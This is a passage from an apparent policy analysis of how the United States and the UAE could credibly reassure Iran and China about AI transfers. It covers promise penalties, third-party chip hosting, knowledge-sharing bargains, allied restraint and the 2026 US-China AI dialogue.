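If nobody can verify what a government does with AI, the government could still try to ensure that misusing it would harm its own interests. Patell and Guest study how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They consider a great power with an overwhelming lead, so their conclusions apply to the UAE only by analogy.

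An expensive show of goodwill is weak evidence of peaceful intentions. An aggressive government would gladly pay the same amount to avoid a preventive attack, because it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from being left alone until its AI is ready. The money is gone whether or not the government later turns aggressive, so spending it doesn't make aggression less attractive.

A promise is more reassuring if breaking it brings a penalty. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive government gains *V* by exploiting its new power and suffers a penalty *m* for breaking its promise. It keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If its lead is overwhelming, *V* might be so large that no penalty would be enough. A fine that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Even if the current government is sincere, its successors might not be,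 and power might change the current leaders.

The UAE's position is easier in one respect, because its gains from using AI against Iran would be limited and it depends on a supplier that could punish it. Suppose coercing Iran would be worth 20 to the UAE and losing American chips would harm it by 50. The UAE's promise not to coerce Iran is then credible if it expects at least a 40% chance that Washington would cut it off. But Iran has to believe this too, and it has little reason to think the United States would punish an ally for putting pressure on Iran. If Iran put the chance at 10%, it would calculate the UAE's expected penalty as only 5, less than the gain of 20.

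One way around this is to let a third country impose the penalty. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. For a promise to Iran, the host could be a state on good terms with both sides, perhaps Oman. The UAE could still use its chips every day, so the arrangement would not have to end. But the UAE would lose much of the independence it wants from having the chips at home.

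A penalty could also take effect automatically. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Chip approvals could similarly lapse unless a neutral panel renewed them. G42's American approval already has an expiry date, but Washington alone decides whether to renew it.

Narrow limits may be easier to trust. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that physically cannot attack first. Such a weapon would have to detect whether an attack was under way, and either side might fool it. A weapon that stops working outside a set area only has to detect its own location. An Emirati air-defence system restricted in this way could not help bomb Iranian territory, but it would still make Iranian missiles less useful for coercion.

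They also suggest giving the US Congress more control over decisions to strike first. Washington would have to change how it behaves, since the Trump administration held that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

Reassuring a rival is easier if it is unsure whether it is in danger. Patell and Guest list three things an adversary might doubt: that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get it, and that the United States would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. If the adversary thinks each is 50% likely given the ones before, the chance that all three are true is 12.5%. A promise that only halved the last probability would lower that chance to about 6%. Iran's doubts about the value of Emirati AI might make modest reassurance enough, at least in peacetime.

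### Giving the rival something too

A supplier could also compensate the rival before the transfer takes effect, most obviously with money. Stafford and Trager (2022) explain in *The IAEA Solution* why sharing knowledge might work when money does not.

In one model, two states race to make a research breakthrough, and new technologies sometimes cause accidents that harm both. The leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But once the leader was far enough ahead, it would no longer need to pay. The laggard expects this, so it refuses the deal.

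Under a knowledge-sharing deal, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the distance between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the race starts again. The laggard therefore always stays close enough to threaten to catch up, which gives the leader a continuing reason to share.

When the rewards for winning are high, the two sides cooperate only if the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, they cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one discovery, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. With a lead of three or more, the leader stops sharing because the laggard is not much of a threat. The deal does not require perfect monitoring, since a little cheating may be tolerable and large-scale cheating would show up in hiring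 and purchases.

This model is more promising for China than for Iran. China competes seriously in AI, so the United States would gain something from its restraint. Iran is so far behind that a threat to resume research would worry nobody. But Iran can threaten the data centres, and the United States might offer something in return for their safety. Sharing AI knowledge with Iran would also make it stronger, and it is hard to imagine Washington or Abu Dhabi accepting that so soon after a war.

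*The IAEA Solution* takes its name from the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries give up nuclear weapons and get help with civilian nuclear energy. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, though they accept that alliances and other factors also contributed to this restraint. Critics of the bargain say that civilian help has spread the skills needed for weapons, and AI is at least as easy to turn to military use as nuclear technology.

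A supplier can reduce that risk by sharing less. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits, which leaves the balance of power mostly unchanged, from sharing power, which shifts it. It suggests offering models built for a single purpose, such as health care, or models one to three generations behind the best. The supplier could monitor their use, slow them down or withdraw them. For Iran, such an offer might include tools for medicine or flood forecasting, along with sanctions relief.

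The features that make an offer safe for the supplier also make it less valuable to the rival. If the United States can withdraw a model at any time, Iran would be unwise to give up anything permanent for it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* accepts that a large concession, such as China stopping its most advanced AI work, might require sharing real power. It also suggests small, reversible steps. For example, China could pause its programme without dismantling it, and restart if the United States broke the agreement.

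The chip trade offers some evidence of how a rival values access it could lose. The United States lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chip industry. China could have other reasons, such as disappointment at not getting better chips, but the low orders fit the idea that a rival prefers independence to a benefit its competitor controls.

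### Whether allies could restrain the supplier

Sharing AI with allies might itself reassure China. Mueller remarks in a footnote that a multinational AI project could do so even if it excluded China, provided Beijing thought that America's allies would moderate American intentions. Allies in a shared project might have a chance to object to decisions that the United States would make alone if it had a monopoly.

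For this to work, the allies would need real influence over how the United States used its AI. Hosting part of the computing would give them some, but the United States could move its most important work home. An agreement that let allies veto certain military uses would give them more, but Washington would be unlikely to sign it. The announced Gulf deals give the UAE no say over American military AI.

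The choice of ally matters too. China might see France or Germany as a restraint on Washington. Iran is less likely to see the UAE that way, because the UAE is one of the states it fears. A partner that had stayed out of the fighting and kept talking to Tehran would reassure Iran more, but might be less willing to join an American project.

### What the United States and China have discussed

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recounts that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The previous one had taken place two years earlier.

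At their summit in September, Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

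Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover ways of testing AI models as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said the two presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. As he described it, the agreement would still let AI choose targets for a human to approve, and he mentioned no way to check that either side complied.

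None of the reported terms concerns transfers of AI to allies. The incident channel could still be useful if a shared data centre failed without explanation. Washington could ask Beijing whether it was responsible, and a quick denial might prevent mistaken retaliation. But Beijing could deny responsibility falsely, so the channel would help most if the two sides also agreed to share technical evidence. It would not help with Iran, which is not part of the dialogue.

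An American decision just before the Shenzhen meeting may matter more for data centres in allied countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying remote access "has been curtailed". If the restrictions work, they will protect the American lead but also remove one of China's reasons for wanting data centres in the Gulf to survive.
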